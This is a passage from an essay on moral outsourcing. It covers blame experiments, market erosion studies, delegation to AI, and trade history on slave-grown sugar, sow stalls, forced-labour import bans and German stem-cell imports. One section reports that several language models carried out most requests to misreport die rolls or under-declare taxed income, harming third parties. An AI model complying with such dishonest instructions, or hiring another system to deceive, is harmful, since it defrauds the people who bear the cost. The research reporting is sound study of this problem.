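A principal can benefit from using an intermediary even if the intermediary accepts no blame. *Intermediation Reduces Punishment (and Reward)* (Coffman, 2011) describes an experiment in which player A could split $10 with a recipient or sell the right to do so to player B, who had no say in the sale. A fourth player could then reduce A's earnings. The recipient got nothing both when A kept all $10 and when A sold the right for $10, since B then had to keep everything to recover the price. The fourth player deducted an average of $5.22 from A in the first case and $4.30 in the second.

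The reduction in punishment was larger when A, the seller, took a smaller profit and left the greedy choice to B, the buyer. If A sold the game for $5 and B kept the whole $10, A lost only $1.27 to punishment. Part of that leniency is reasonable, because A made no more than an equal split would have given. But the recipient was as badly off as if A had kept everything. Coffman found that punishment fell even though selling left the poorest player with less.

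In a different design, which Coffman called the Taking Game, using a third party made no reliable difference to the punishment. A first mover who ended up with $10 lost $4.08 without a third party and $3.67 with one. One possible explanation is that selling sounds like ordinary business. Another is that taking money from someone is more outrageous than failing to share it. In a follow-up with 24 people, the first mover could let the recipient hold the $10 and then require an intermediary to take some of it and pass it on. This reduced the punishment for making $10 from $7.67 to $6.38, but made no difference at profits of $8 or less.

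The samples are small, so the contrast is weak evidence. If it is real, people might blame a buyer of ore dug by badly treated miners less than a buyer of seized land.

Blame also depends on what people compare the buyer with. *Dirty Work, Clean Hands* (Paharia, Kassam and colleagues, 2009) starts from a real case in 2005, when the drug company Merck sold the rights to two cancer drugs to a smaller company, Ovation, which then raised the price. Some patients' monthly costs rose from $160 to $1,100, while Merck continued to make the drugs.

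Paharia and colleagues presented 150 people recruited online with a story about a company that sells a cancer drug for $3 a pill. In one version, the company raises the price to $9. In the other, it sells the rights to a smaller company, which raises the price to $15. People who read only one version rated how unethical the first company's behaviour was, from 1 (not at all) to 10 (very). The direct price rise scored 6.85 and the sale 5.05, even though the sale left patients worse off.

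People who read both versions together did the opposite, judging the sale slightly worse on average. The same reversal occurred with 165 people who read about a developer. He either cleaned up 40% of the toxic waste on some land before building houses, or sold the land to another developer who cleaned up none of it.

In these stories, the indirect act also did more harm, so the stories can't isolate the effect of indirectness. Paharia and colleagues therefore held the harm constant in later experiments. They concluded that people excuse indirect harm partly because they think the company had less knowledge or control, and partly because they don't ask, unless prompted, why the company used an intermediary. When people did reflect, indirectness mattered to them only as a sign that the company had less knowledge or control. A further experiment found an effect on whether people intended to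 buy from the company.

A buyer's good name may therefore last only until somebody compares its conduct with that of a company that does the work itself, which campaigners can easily do. The comparison also affects how much a constraint reassures other people, since a neighbour who makes it carefully will trust the buyer less than a neighbour who sees only its clean record.

### Markets and the replacement excuse

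In *Morals and Markets*, Falk and Szech (2013) asked people to choose between money and the life of a mouse. The mice were surplus laboratory animals, which the laboratory would have killed if nobody saved them. Some participants decided alone. Others bargained as buyers and sellers, and if they agreed on a price, both made money and the mouse died. People were more willing to let a mouse die for a given sum in the market than when they decided alone.

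One objection is that the market differed from the individual decision in several ways at once. Traders had repeated chances to make a deal, whereas people deciding alone chose once. In *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir separated trading from repetition and found that repetition alone could account for the change, since a seller who refuses several times and accepts once still counts as having accepted. It is also debatable how participants understood their choice, since someone who took the money could tell himself that he had failed to rescue a mouse rather than killed one.

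For outsourcing, though, the finding about repetition may matter more. A state or company that has to stay competitive faces the same temptation every month, and if it decides each purchase on its merits, it has many chances to give in.

Bartling, Weber and Yao (2015), in *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, built a laboratory market that is closer to the ore example. Sellers could make a product cheaply and harm a third party, or pay more to avoid most of the harm. Many buyers in Switzerland consistently paid extra for the less harmful product, even when sellers faced more competition or buyers had less information. This resembles the better of the two equilibria in Kaufmann and colleagues' model. Harmful production was more common in the same market in China, although Chinese and Swiss participants showed similar concern for others outside the market. In both countries, people cared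 less about the third party as consumers than when they made a comparable decision alone.

In *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, Bartling and Özdemir tested the excuse that somebody else would do it anyway. Participants could take a selfish action, and in some cases they knew that another participant would get the chance to take it if they refused. People were more selfish when someone else could step in, but only if no social norm clearly classed the action as immoral.

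So the excuse seems to work mainly when people are already unsure whether an act is wrong. Hardly anyone doubts that burning down a family's house is wrong, but many people have no settled view about buying timber from a company that did so, and the excuse may persuade them.

### Giving the job to a machine

A human agent can refuse an instruction, and the person giving it has to put it into words. Machines can remove both obstacles. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) studied this effect in 13 experiments in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. More than 8,000 people took part, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary of the research, *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*.

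Most of the experiments used a test of honesty. A participant sees the result of a die roll, reports a number, and earns that many US cents. Over ten rolls, an honest person earns 35 cents on average, and someone who always reports a six earns 60.

In the first main experiment, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had a machine do it. Those who used a machine instructed it in one of three ways. Some wrote rules for what to report for each roll. Some chose a set of training examples in which the reports were always accurate, sometimes inflated, or always six. The rest set a goal by turning a seven-notch dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

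About 95% of the people who reported for themselves were honest, compared with about 75% of those who used rules, about 50% of those who used examples, and only about 15% of those who used the dial. Between a third and a half of the people who used the dial cheated as much as they could. The comparison depends on which dial settings are counted as honest, but Köbis and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared the numbers reported.

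They had predicted more cheating with examples and the dial, because both let a person get the machine to cheat without telling it how. They had not predicted the drop in honesty with rules, where a person who cheats has to write down that a two should be reported as a six. So deniability can't be the whole explanation, and some people apparently find it easier to tell a machine to lie than to lie themselves.

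In a second experiment, 801 people used the same methods, but those with a machine could choose to report for themselves instead. About half delegated, whichever method was available, and their honesty was almost the same as in the first experiment. Köbis and colleagues had expected more people to delegate when the method was vaguer, but people seem to have used moral cover when they had it without seeking it out.

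Many commercial contracts work like the dial. A timber contract that leaves the method to the company lets the customer ask for profit without mentioning what the company must do to earn it. The launderer's contract in Jewish law was supposed to keep the customer out of the decision, but the dial experiments suggest that customers may also like such contracts because they don't have to say what they want.

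Köbis and colleagues then had 390 people write plain-language instructions for both human and machine agents. About a quarter of the instructions asked for at least some cheating, by the writers' own classification, and writers requested no more cheating from machines than from people. Another 975 people acted as the human agents and could earn a bonus by following instructions, yet they carried out only 42% of the requests for full cheating. The language model GPT-4 carried out 93%. Both followed honest instructions more than 96% of the time.

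The gap remained when people received the instructions written for machines and machines received those written for people, so the wording doesn't explain it. It also appeared in a tax game, in which participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, with 35% of the declared amount going to the Red Cross. Human agents carried out 26% of requests to declare nothing, and GPT-4 carried out 61%. In this game, people did ask machines to cheat slightly more, wanting them to declare 82.9% of income on average, compared with 85.0% for human agents.

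Three other models behaved much like GPT-4. In another die-roll test, Llama 3.3 obeyed 79% of the requests to cheat fully, while GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each obeyed 98%.

Köbis and colleagues also tried adding warnings to the models' instructions. A general reminder about fairness and integrity was less effective than a direct ban on misreporting die rolls, which worked best at the end of the user's request. The warnings had the most effect on GPT-4, the oldest of the four models. A ban that must name each task in advance is hard to use widely because whoever writes it must foresee every way of cheating.

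All four models date from 2023 or 2024, and their makers have since replaced them, so these percentages are a poor guide to how models behave at the end of 2026. The results for rules, examples and the dial are less likely to be out of date, because they measure what people ask for rather than what a language model agrees to do.

A wrongdoer who depends on human staff has to find people willing to do the work, and some refuse even when it costs them money. If machines do comply more readily than people, a wrongdoer can instead expand by copying a compliant machine at almost constant unit cost, which brings pass-through close to 1.

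People can also delegate by choosing an agent instead of instructing one. In a supplementary study, Köbis and colleagues showed principals the past die-roll reports of several human and machine agents. Principals preferred the dishonest agents and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. In Ao and Wu's model, by contrast, some people choose an AI because its inability to cheat reassures their partner, but principals in the die-roll task had no partner to reassure.

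### How people judge those who rely on AI

It is less clear whether an AI shields its user from blame. Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) studied this for advice in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* Decision-makers chose between keeping 100 points for themselves and keeping 60 while a climate charity got 40. Some first read advice, written by a person or by GPT-4, recommending one of the options. A representative sample of 633 Americans then judged the decision-makers. Each evaluator could spend up to 20 points to punish a decision-maker, who lost 3 points for every point spent.

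Evaluators spent an average of 5.41 points to punish someone who had been selfish without any advice. They spent 4.34 if the person had been advised to be selfish, and 6.12 if the person had ignored advice to be generous. It made no difference whether the advice came from a person or from GPT-4 (for selfish advice, 4.35 points with a person and 4.33 with GPT-4). Evaluators considered selfish people more responsible when they had followed an AI's advice than when they had followed a person's, but didn't punish them more.

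Even the harshest of these punishments left the selfish option much more profitable. Someone who kept 100 points without advice lost about 16 and finished with about 84, while someone who kept 60 lost about 6 and finished with about 54.

Advice differs from delegation because the person advised still makes the choice. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) came closer to delegation in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* by asking what people consider appropriate when a language model divides money for someone. Participants earned a bonus for guessing the most common answer in their group, which encouraged them to report the social norm instead of their own opinion.

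In the first of two experiments, 1,153 people in Britain rated all eleven ways to split £10 in whole pounds, on a scale from −1 (very inappropriate) to 1 (very appropriate). An equal split got the highest rating whether a person or a model made the decision. But eight of the eleven splits got lower ratings when a model made them. The largest gap, about 0.21, was for giving the recipient £4.

The equal split also lost about 0.20. That is hard to explain if people only object to using AI to hide greed, since someone who gives away half has no greed to hide. People may dislike the delegation itself, perhaps because they think a person should make such decisions. But the gap was larger for selfish splits than for generous ones, so suspicion of the user's motives could also contribute.

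In the second experiment, with 1,505 Americans, one side proposed a split, but the rules now also let the other side reject it, leaving both with nothing. Participants thought it no less appropriate for a model to reject an offer for its user than for a person to do so. They also thought it more acceptable to turn down a generous offer from a model than the same offer from a person. So people don't seem to mind a machine that enforces fairness for someone, but they are less comfortable with one that proposes how to divide the money.

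These findings do not show how much blame a principal would avoid by giving a machine B's role in the Zurich game. Receivers would shift most of the blame to the machine if they regarded it as another person, as the evaluators of advice seemed to, but would leave most of it with the principal if they regarded the machine as a die.

### Small stakes and firm constraints

Most participants in these experiments gave no sign of having a side constraint, and the sums were too small to show whether any of them did. Always reporting a six earns about 25 cents more than reporting honestly. Someone who turns down 25 cents might have a firm rule against lying, or might just prefer not to lie when so little is at stake. To tell which, an experimenter would have to keep raising the payment for lying until it outweighed a mere preference.

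Low-stakes experiments can still show that an apparent constraint is narrower than it looks. Köbis and colleagues assigned people to the groups at random, so about 95% of those who used the dial would presumably have been honest if they had reported for themselves, but only about 15% were honest with the dial. For most people, then, what kept them honest in person was closer to a reluctance to tell the lie themselves, or to see themselves as liars, than to a rule against every means of deception.

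The honest 15% are more likely to have firm constraints, and average results are weak evidence of how they behave. It would be useful to know whether the same people would also refuse to hire a dishonest agent, buy from one, or keep an accidental profit from one, but most of the experiments test only one kind of involvement.

The harms are also mild. A receiver in Zurich lost 12 francs when the split was unfair, and a false report of a die roll costs only the research budget money. People might be much less willing to order an eviction than a false report. But the rewards for an eviction are larger, and the people in the valley are further away than students in the same laboratory.

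Companies and states also have written rules, lawyers and auditors, unlike a student setting a dial in an experiment. These could make an organisation more reliable than its members, or give it more intermediaries to hide behind. The Zurich students learned within ten rounds that delegating paid, and an organisation that competes for years has far longer to learn it.

The principal in all of these experiments was a person, so the results cannot show whether an AI system that refuses to deceive anyone would also refuse to hire another system to do it. That depends on whether its makers wrote the rule against deception to cover hiring others to deceive, and on whether training it to refuse requests to deceive also leads it to refuse requests to hire a deceiver.

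## Trade records: slave-grown sugar, pig meat and forced-labour goods

Countries have had to choose between doing something themselves and buying from others who do it, with far more at stake than a few cents. Britain freed the enslaved workers on its sugar plantations, then bought sugar from slaveholders in Cuba and Brazil. It banned its farmers from keeping pregnant sows in narrow stalls, but kept importing pork from countries that allowed them. The United States had long ago abolished slavery, but for most of the twentieth century it admitted goods made by forced labourers abroad.

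In each case, foreign sellers could use a method that domestic producers could not, so trade records give some idea of how outsourcing affects prices, producers and victims. The records are harder to interpret than an experiment because harvests, diseases and other laws changed at the same time.

### Giving up sugar

In an early campaign against buying the products of slavery, the London pamphleteer William Fox urged families to abstain from West Indian sugar and rum. His twelve-page pamphlet, *An address to the people of Great Britain* (1791), cost a halfpenny and had reached its twelfth edition by the end of the year. A Philadelphia printer reissued it in 1792.

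Fox argued that customers drive the slave trade, because traders and planters are in effect working for them. He also calculated how long a family would have to go without sugar and rum to spare one person from slavery or death. This calculation treats pass-through as 1. If other buyers bought half of what the family gave up, the family would have to abstain for twice as long for the same result.

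In the nineteenth century, American and British abolitionists in the free produce movement opened shops that sold only goods made by free workers. The movement stayed small. Free-labour cotton and sugar usually cost more and were harder to find, the quality was often worse, and shopkeepers had trouble proving where their stock came from. Some abolitionists also came to think the movement distracted people from politics. And while it had few customers, most of the free-grown goods they bought would otherwise have gone to someone else, which is the problem of reshuffling.

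### Britain's Sugar Act of 1846

For twelve years after emancipation in 1834, Britain's import duties came close to banning slave-grown sugar from domestic consumption. In *The Price and Welfare Consequences of the British Sugar Act of 1846*, the economic historian Christopher Absell (2025) uses monthly prices and shipments from ten suppliers to reconstruct what happened when this policy ended. Absell finds that duties on foreign sugar averaged 288% of its price between 1834 and 1846, against 72% for sugar from the colonies. Merchants still brought foreign sugar through British ports, but sent it on to continental Europe.

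This policy became expensive after 1838, when the law stopped tying freed people to plantations as "apprentices". West Indian output fell by an average of about 26%, and the price of sugar in Britain rose to a 20-year high. In August 1846, Lord John Russell's government cut the duty on foreign sugar from 63 shillings a hundredweight (112 lb) to 21 shillings. The colonial duty stayed at 14 shillings, and the two duties were equal by 1854.

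Lord George Bentinck, who led the opposition, told the Commons that Britain had already paid £20 million to compensate slave owners and another £24 million in higher sugar prices to discourage slavery elsewhere. He believed that almost anyone except a free trader would happily pay an extra penny a pound to keep slave-grown sugar out. The abolitionist Thomas Buxton had made a similar appeal in a letter reproduced in The National Archives' *The Great Experiment*.

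Some supporters of the Act admitted it would encourage the slave trade but thought cheap sugar for the working class was worth it. Others used the replacement argument, saying that Europeans would eat the sugar if the British didn't. A smaller group, including former prime minister Robert Peel, hoped that open competition would destroy slavery by showing that free workers were more productive. The Commons passed the Act by 265 votes to 135.

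Huzzey (2010), in *Free Trade, Free Labour, and Slave Sugar in Victorian Britain*, sees this as a dispute between two kinds of abolitionist, though historians have often described it as a victory of free trade over abolitionism. Some abolitionists believed that slavery was inefficient as well as wrong, and that refusing to use slaves was therefore no handicap. Others accepted that slavery could be profitable and expected its punishment to come from outside the market. The first belief became hard to maintain when the West Indies declined after losing their protection.

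Few people in government imagined that Britain could easily do without slave labour altogether. In 1846 the Earl of Clarendon, president of the Board of Trade, said that Britain owed even its "very position in the world as a nation" to what slaves produced (quoted in Tuffnell's review of Huzzey's later book).

### Who gained from slave-grown sugar

Sugar became much cheaper. The Grey Coat Hospital, a London school, paid 8.5 pence a pound in 1840 and 4.5 pence in 1848, though an earlier cut in the colonial duty accounts for part of the fall. Absell estimates that British buyers received about 90% of the benefit of the lower duty on foreign sugar, and planters and merchants abroad about 10%. The buyers' share is an upper limit, because he had to assume that British importers kept nothing.

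From 1846 to 1852, foreign sugar made up 24% of British spending on sugar imports, and Cuba and Brazil supplied two thirds of that. Britain still re-exported some of it to Europe, but foreign suppliers provided about 15% of the sugar that stayed in Britain. The old duties had kept them almost entirely out of that market. Absell values the gain to consumers at 31% to 43% of their earlier sugar consumption, and attributes 57% of that gain to Cuba and Brazil.

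Britain as a whole gained almost nothing, because the decline of trade with the West Indies offset the benefits of cheaper foreign sugar. Absell's estimates of the overall effect range from a loss of 0.15 percentage points of real income to a gain of 0.05. The government had expected larger sales to raise tax revenue, but its revenue from sugar fell in the years after the Act.

When Britain bought sugar from slaveholders, West Indian planters tried to pass their losses on to their workers, including people Britain had recently freed. In Antigua, the daily wage for field work fell from 1 shilling and 10 pence to 6 pence. Earl Grey, the minister for the colonies, praised the "cheerfulness" with which labourers in Barbados accepted lower pay. They had little choice, since the island was crowded and they could not get land of their own. In British Guiana and some other colonies, labourers resisted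 and planters had to absorb more of the fall in price.

The effect on slavery itself is harder to measure. A British consul reported that sugar exports from Pernambuco, in north-eastern Brazil, rose from 40,000 to 61,000 tons soon after the Act, which he attributed to lower duties and a good harvest. Slave ships also brought more people to Pernambuco and Bahia in 1846–1851 than in 1840–1845. Absell puts the increase at 994 people a year, but also gives a total of 12,780, which would be more than 2,000 a year. In Cuba, a hurricane in 1846 disrupted both exports and the slave trade, and neither picked up until the 1850s.

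Absell concludes that Bentinck was right and that the Act stimulated slavery. That seems likely for Brazil, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. Buyers received most of the duty cut, which suggests that foreign sellers could send Britain more sugar without a much higher price. They could have done that by growing more or by sending less to Europe, and only growing more would have required more slaves. Still, if Europeans had been ready to take everything Britain refused, as some of the Act's supporters claimed, opening the British market should not have raised Pernambuco's exports. The good harvest can explain some of the rise in those exports, but it probably can't explain why planters were also buying more slaves.

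Free workers did not win the competition as Peel had hoped they would. Cuba and Brazil took a growing share of the British market until the 1870s. Subsidised European beet sugar then undercut both free and slave plantations.

### Britain's ban on sow stalls

A sow stall is a metal enclosure in which a pregnant pig cannot turn round. In 1991 the British government legislated to ban stalls and tethers from the start of 1999. It estimated that complying would cost the industry about £9 million in total, according to a ministerial answer in Hansard (1999), the parliamentary record. Farmers had eight years to change, and would have had to replace many of the old systems anyway.

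Ministers didn't expect the ban to do the industry much harm. When asked in April 1998 how it would affect competitiveness, one minister said that nobody had assessed its impact but that it would help farmers advertise their high welfare standards (Hansard, 1998). He also pointed out that farrowing crates, which confine a sow around the time she gives birth, were still legal.

The British pig herd shrank by 40% between 1997 and 2007, according to *The English Pig Industry, First Report Of Session 2008-09*, Faunalytics' summary of a parliamentary inquiry. But from 2001, annual consumption of fresh pork and processed pig meat other than bacon and ham rose from 700,000 to 900,000 tonnes, and Denmark and the Netherlands supplied the increase. Most EU countries did not have to give up sow stalls until 2013, so some of the imported meat presumably came from sows kept in them.

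The House of Commons committee on environment, food and rural affairs published the inquiry's report, *The English pig industry*, in 2009. Pig Progress' *UK to insist on EU pig welfare equality* (2009) reported the committee's finding that moving 14 years ahead of the rest of the EU had put farmers at a "serious disadvantage" and was a significant factor in driving many of them out of business.

The ban was one of several causes. World pig prices collapsed in 1998, before the ban took effect, and even the most efficient British farms lost money. Farmers also blamed disease, feed prices and environmental rules, while some witnesses doubted that British farms were run efficiently, according to UK Parliament's *English pig industry report* (2009). Britain had also banned feed containing meat and bone meal, which some foreign producers were still using, as an opposition MP complained in Parliament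 (Hansard, 1999).

If £9 million is close to the true cost, the ban alone can hardly explain the loss of two fifths of the herd. But that estimate dated from 1991, when nobody could have known that the deadline would fall during a slump. A farmer who had borrowed to rebuild his sheds would have been repaying the loan while losing money on every pig he sold. However, the herd stopped shrinking in about 2006, well before foreign farmers had to rebuild their sheds. So the ban probably hastened closures that low prices had begun, and it did not put the industry into permanent decline.

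Farmers also felt that shops kept most of what customers paid. In 2008 a pig farmer from Howden in Yorkshire said that the retail price of pig products had risen by 160p a kilo in a year, while the farm price had risen by 26p (The Pig Site, *Pig Farms Put "in a Spiral of Decline"*, 2008). He was campaigning for his industry, so his figures may not be typical, but if they are, high-welfare farmers were getting little of the premium that ministers had hoped for.

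The government could have refused imports produced in ways it had banned at home. In March 1999 a minister said in Hansard that refusing them would break Britain's obligations to the EU and the World Trade Organization (WTO), and that he would instead urge retailers and caterers to consider animal welfare when they bought pork. Britain has since left the EU but is still in the WTO.

Stalls became illegal across the EU in 2013 because the EU changed its law, and there is little sign that British customers caused this by choosing different pork. Some countries were slow to comply. Pig World reported that, after a 2015 inquiry into the prices farmers receive, the same Commons committee was still pressing the government to ensure the ban was enforced everywhere.

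### American laws against forced-labour imports

Section 307 of the US Tariff Act of 1930 prohibits importing anything that forced labourers wholly or partly produced. It was the first law of its kind and for more than 90 years the only one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 301 Investigation*. But Congress made an exception for goods that American producers could not supply in sufficient quantity. As more manufacturing moved abroad, importers found the exception easier to use, and customs officers stopped no products between 2000 and 2015, according to the Service's *Section 307 and Imports Produced by Forced Labor*.

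The exception lifted the ban wherever American producers couldn't meet demand, which suggests that Congress was thinking mainly of those producers. A constrained agent that adopted the same rule would buy from wrongdoers whenever it ran short of clean supplies, which is when outsourcing to them is most useful.

Congress repealed the exception in an act dated 2015 that took effect in 2016. Since then, customs has blocked more products than in the previous 85 years.

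A stricter law, the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act (UFLPA), came into force in June 2022. It applies to Xinjiang, a region of western China where state agencies transfer Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim minorities into work they cannot freely refuse. Under the Act, customs presumes that anything made wholly or partly in Xinjiang was made with forced labour. An importer can get detained goods released only by showing that the Act doesn't apply to them or by giving "clear and convincing evidence" that nobody was forced to make them. The same presumption covers goods from companies on an official list. In August 2026 the government added 43 companies, its largest single addition, bringing the total to 187, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *DHS Adds 43 Companies to UFLPA Entity List in Largest-Ever Single Expansion* (2026).

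By then customs had refused entry to more than 24,300 shipments worth nearly $1 billion, and had stopped far more for inspection. Early in 2026, Reuters put the value of shipments stopped since 2022 at $3.94 billion, with 82% of it in a category of goods that includes solar panels. But the annual value fell from $1.78 billion in 2024 to $187.7 million in 2025.

Shipment counts are a poor guide to whether enforcement is getting stricter. In January 2026, U.S. Customs and Border Protection (2026) began counting each import transaction separately, so the same cargo can now produce a higher count. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reports that customs detained 17,651 shipments, worth about $295 million, between the start of the 2025 fiscal year and April 2026. That averages about $17,000 per shipment, whereas the older figures imply more than $200,000.

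A fall in the value of shipments stopped could mean that importers had removed forced labour from their supply chains or that officers were checking less. *Assessing the Impact of the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act*, a report from the Washington research institute CSIS, favours the second explanation for part of 2025. Customs stopped only 14 shipments that July, and the government had added no companies to the list for months.

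Under either law, officers seize a tiny share of American imports, about 0.03% by value according to the Progressive Policy Institute. If the laws have a substantial effect, it must come mainly from importers changing suppliers to avoid losing a cargo.

### What importers did

Many importers changed suppliers. Maystadt, Tsang and Van Biesebroeck (2026) studied the American ban on Xinjiang cotton in *Tracing Sanctions through the Value Chain*. China's direct exports of cotton and cotton products to the United States fell by 19% where trade continued, and the number of trading links fell by 4%. The drop was largest for the Chinese provinces that bought most from Xinjiang, which is good evidence that the ban caused it.

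The RAND Corporation looked at a wider range of products. According to FreightWaves' *US imports high percentage of goods made with forced labor*, it estimated that direct imports from China of goods at risk of involving forced labour fell by about 12% after the UFLPA became law, and that their prices may have risen by about 4%. RAND's *Combating Forced Labor in Global Supply Chains* (2025) warns that deeper ties to Xinjiang will be difficult to remove.

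Cotton shows why, because a shirt sewn in one country may contain yarn from a second and cotton from a third. If the ban had worked along the whole supply chain, American imports should have fallen most from countries that buy a lot of Chinese cotton. Maystadt and colleagues found only a very weak relationship of this kind. *Disentangling the Knot* (2022), by staff at the US International Trade Commission, had already described yarn and fabric exported through other countries as a significant route for Xinjiang cotton into the United States.

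Laboratory tests of clothing suggest that the problem has recently got worse. The testing company Oritain analyses about 1,000 garments a year from 40 brands. In 2025, 13% of them contained cotton from restricted regions, up from 6% the year before, according to Retail Gazette's *The invisible cotton problem returning to global supply chains* (2026). Oritain (2026) emphasises that 90% of brands had at least one positive result, but that figure adds little, because with about 25 garments tested per brand, nearly every brand would have one if 13% of garments were tainted and they were spread evenly. Oritain also sells the tests that it says companies need, but a doubling of the rate in one year is still hard to dismiss.

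One proposed explanation is that the Chinese state and Chinese companies control more and more of the data investigators would need to trace a shipment. Reisboard points out in *Trade Network Could Erode Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act* that seven of the ten countries with major hubs in Alibaba's logistics network have had more than $1 million of goods detained under the UFLPA. But several of those countries, including Vietnam and Malaysia, are large exporters with close ties to Chinese industry, and would probably have had goods detained even without Alibaba.

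### Where the refused goods went

A manufacturer can stay in Xinjiang and keep its American customers by using materials made without forced labour in the goods it sells them and Xinjiang materials in the rest. The University of Nottingham found clothing companies dividing their supply chains in this way. CSIS reports that the largest Chinese makers of solar modules have also set up separate production lines for panels going to the United States, using non-Chinese polysilicon (the purified silicon in solar cells).

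CSIS also cites BBC tests of tins and tubes of tomato paste labelled as Italian. Some of those sold in Britain and the EU contained Chinese tomatoes, which investigators traced to Xinjiang, but none of those sold in the United States did.

Importers can also send a detained shipment to another country. In a 2023 KPMG survey, 45% of companies whose goods had been stopped under the UFLPA said they had done this. Xinjiang's direct exports to Canada, Britain and the EU rose by 465% between 2021 and 2025, according to the Victims of Communism Memorial Foundation's *China's Solar Industry Redesigned Itself Around U.S. Forced Labor Law*. The foundation campaigns for wider bans, and its figure includes goods made without forced labour and exports that would have grown anyway. Australia and Japan, which have no import ban, bought about $4.8 billion and $6.7 billion of Chinese goods from high-risk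 sectors in 2024, according to the Uyghur Human Rights Project's *Redirected Risk*.

Some evidence suggests that refused goods are not always diverted to other buyers. Maystadt and colleagues found that European imports of Chinese cotton goods fell significantly, although the EU had no ban. They should have risen if the refused cotton had simply gone to Europe. The researchers ruled out lower prices and the wish to keep selling to America as explanations, and think European companies were probably worried about their reputations. A ban in one country can apparently make a purchase less respectable in another, much as Glover thought one scientist's refusal might affect his colleagues.

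The practice has continued in Xinjiang. Chinese government reports suggest that state agencies carried out about 3 million labour transfers in 2023, significantly more than in 2022. The area planted with cotton in Xinjiang reached a record in 2025/26, while it fell in the rest of China. USDA's *Cotton outlook* (2026) attributes the shift to state subsidies for Xinjiang's farmers and to lower labour costs, more machinery and better yields there. Xinjiang's share of the world's capacity to make polysilicon fell from about 41% in 2021 to 25% in 2025, but output can rise while a region's share falls if the industry is growing fast. Xinjiang's share of China's production of the cruder silicon used to make polysilicon rose to 53%.

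Companies in the region have lost money. A state-owned producer of PVC, the plastic used in vinyl flooring, reported that its operating income fell by 18%, 28% and 19% in the three years from 2022, and a large textile company said it had lost its entire international market. But the state has helped some of the affected companies with subsidies, tax cuts and cheap loans. CSIS argues that the law has been very successful in changing what companies do, but that it is too early to judge its effect on forced labour. The number of transfers might have grown faster without the law, though CSIS accepts that the pressure may also have encouraged the government to use transfers more.

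### What the three cases have in common

Buyers gained from cheaper goods in each case, though probably by less than the outsourcing proposal implies. Cheap sugar benefited British households a lot but added almost nothing to the British economy. The 4% rise in the price of at-risk American imports suggests a modest saving. Many of those goods were not made with forced labour, however, so the saving on those that were must have been larger.

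Apart from the victims, the clearest losers were producers at home who followed the rule. In the ore economy, a constrained agent could switch from digging to farming without loss, but Antiguan field workers and Yorkshire pig farmers couldn't change occupation so easily. A country that bans a method and then buys the product abroad may be better off on average while ruining the citizens who gave up that method.

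An import ban protects those producers, and governments often defend it in these terms. When the United States extended its list in 2026, the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, said that American workers must not be "undercut and cheated" by companies using slave labour, as HSToday's *DHS Adds Companies to the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act Entity List* reports. A ban remedies the handicap differently from outsourcing, by denying the rivals a market instead of sharing in what they produce. But it works only inside the country's borders. An American company that makes polysilicon without forced labour still competes with Xinjiang's prices abroad, and American companies that use polysilicon pay more for it than their foreign rivals do.

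A ban's effect on the practice seems to depend a good deal on whether sellers can win back customers by changing. American customs relaxed an order against a palm oil producer after finding that it had fixed its forced-labour problems, according to Holland & Knight. A company can choose to make such changes when the American market is worth more to it than the savings from forced labour. Companies in Xinjiang face a government that wants the labour transfers for its own reasons and will pay to continue them. Uzbekistan appears to have dismantled a similar system of state-imposed labour, but CSIS notes that such changes can take a decade or more and usually have several causes.

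It also depends on how many other buyers are left. Canada and Mexico already ban forced-labour products, and the EU's ban is due to apply from December 2027. The United States has tried to speed the spread of such bans with tariffs. Since July 2026 it has charged 10% to 12.5% on many imports from 60 economies, after investigating them for failing to ban forced-labour goods, as Greenberg Traurig's *USTR Imposes New Section 301 Forced Labor Tariffs on Imports* explains. These economies supply about 99% of American imports. The tariffs apply whether or not goods were made with forced labour, so they give a mine or a farm no reason to treat its workers better. They can reduce forced labour only if they lead other governments to ban goods made with it.

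## Public bodies that buy what their own law forbids them to do

Governments that regulate what importers may buy are also buyers. Germany lets its researchers import cells that nobody may derive in Germany, and German tax authorities buy bank records that officials could not lawfully take. American agencies buy location data that they might need a warrant to demand from a phone company. British ministers receive intelligence from foreign services that may have tortured someone to get it. Judges and legislators have had to explain in writing why they accept or reject these arrangements, so the four cases show what safeguards a public buyer can adopt and how well they work.

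### Stem cells and the cut-off date

Embryonic stem cells can develop into many kinds of tissue, and a laboratory can keep a population of them, called a line, dividing for years. Deriving a new line normally destroys an embryo. Germany's Embryo Protection Act of 1990 prohibits this but didn't mention importing lines from abroad. In 2000 the researcher Oliver Brüstle applied for funding for a project that needed imported cells. According to Taupitz, in *The German Stem Cell Act*, some people thought imports were allowed because the law didn't mention them, and others thought the omission was an oversight.

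The German parliament's *Stem Cell Act* (2002) bans the import and use of embryonic stem cells, except for research on lines that laboratories abroad had derived before 1 January 2002, six months before the Act took effect. One of its stated purposes is to prevent "demand in Germany from causing the derivation of embryonic stem cells".

The cut-off is meant to remove foreign laboratories' incentive to derive new lines for German customers, since those lines would be too recent to sell in Germany. German customers can buy only existing lines, which keep multiplying like the cell lines behind the Covid-19 vaccines, so pass-through should be zero.

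The Act also requires that the embryos be left over from fertility treatment and that nobody paid the donors. The research must have an important aim that other cells could not serve. A federal agency must approve each project after hearing from an ethics commission, and lists it in a public register. Anyone who imports or uses the cells without approval risks up to three years in prison.

Critics accused Germany of double standards for leaving foreigners to do what it condemned and then using the results. Some compared this to receiving stolen goods. Germany's National Ethics Council rejected the comparison because someone who buys stolen goods normally encourages more theft, while using foreign cell lines does not normally lead anyone to derive more. It added that many countries permit deriving the lines, whereas theft is a crime everywhere. Taupitz adds that fertility clinics in Germany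 already relied on knowledge from destructive embryo research abroad, and that German law lets clinics discard embryos they cannot use.

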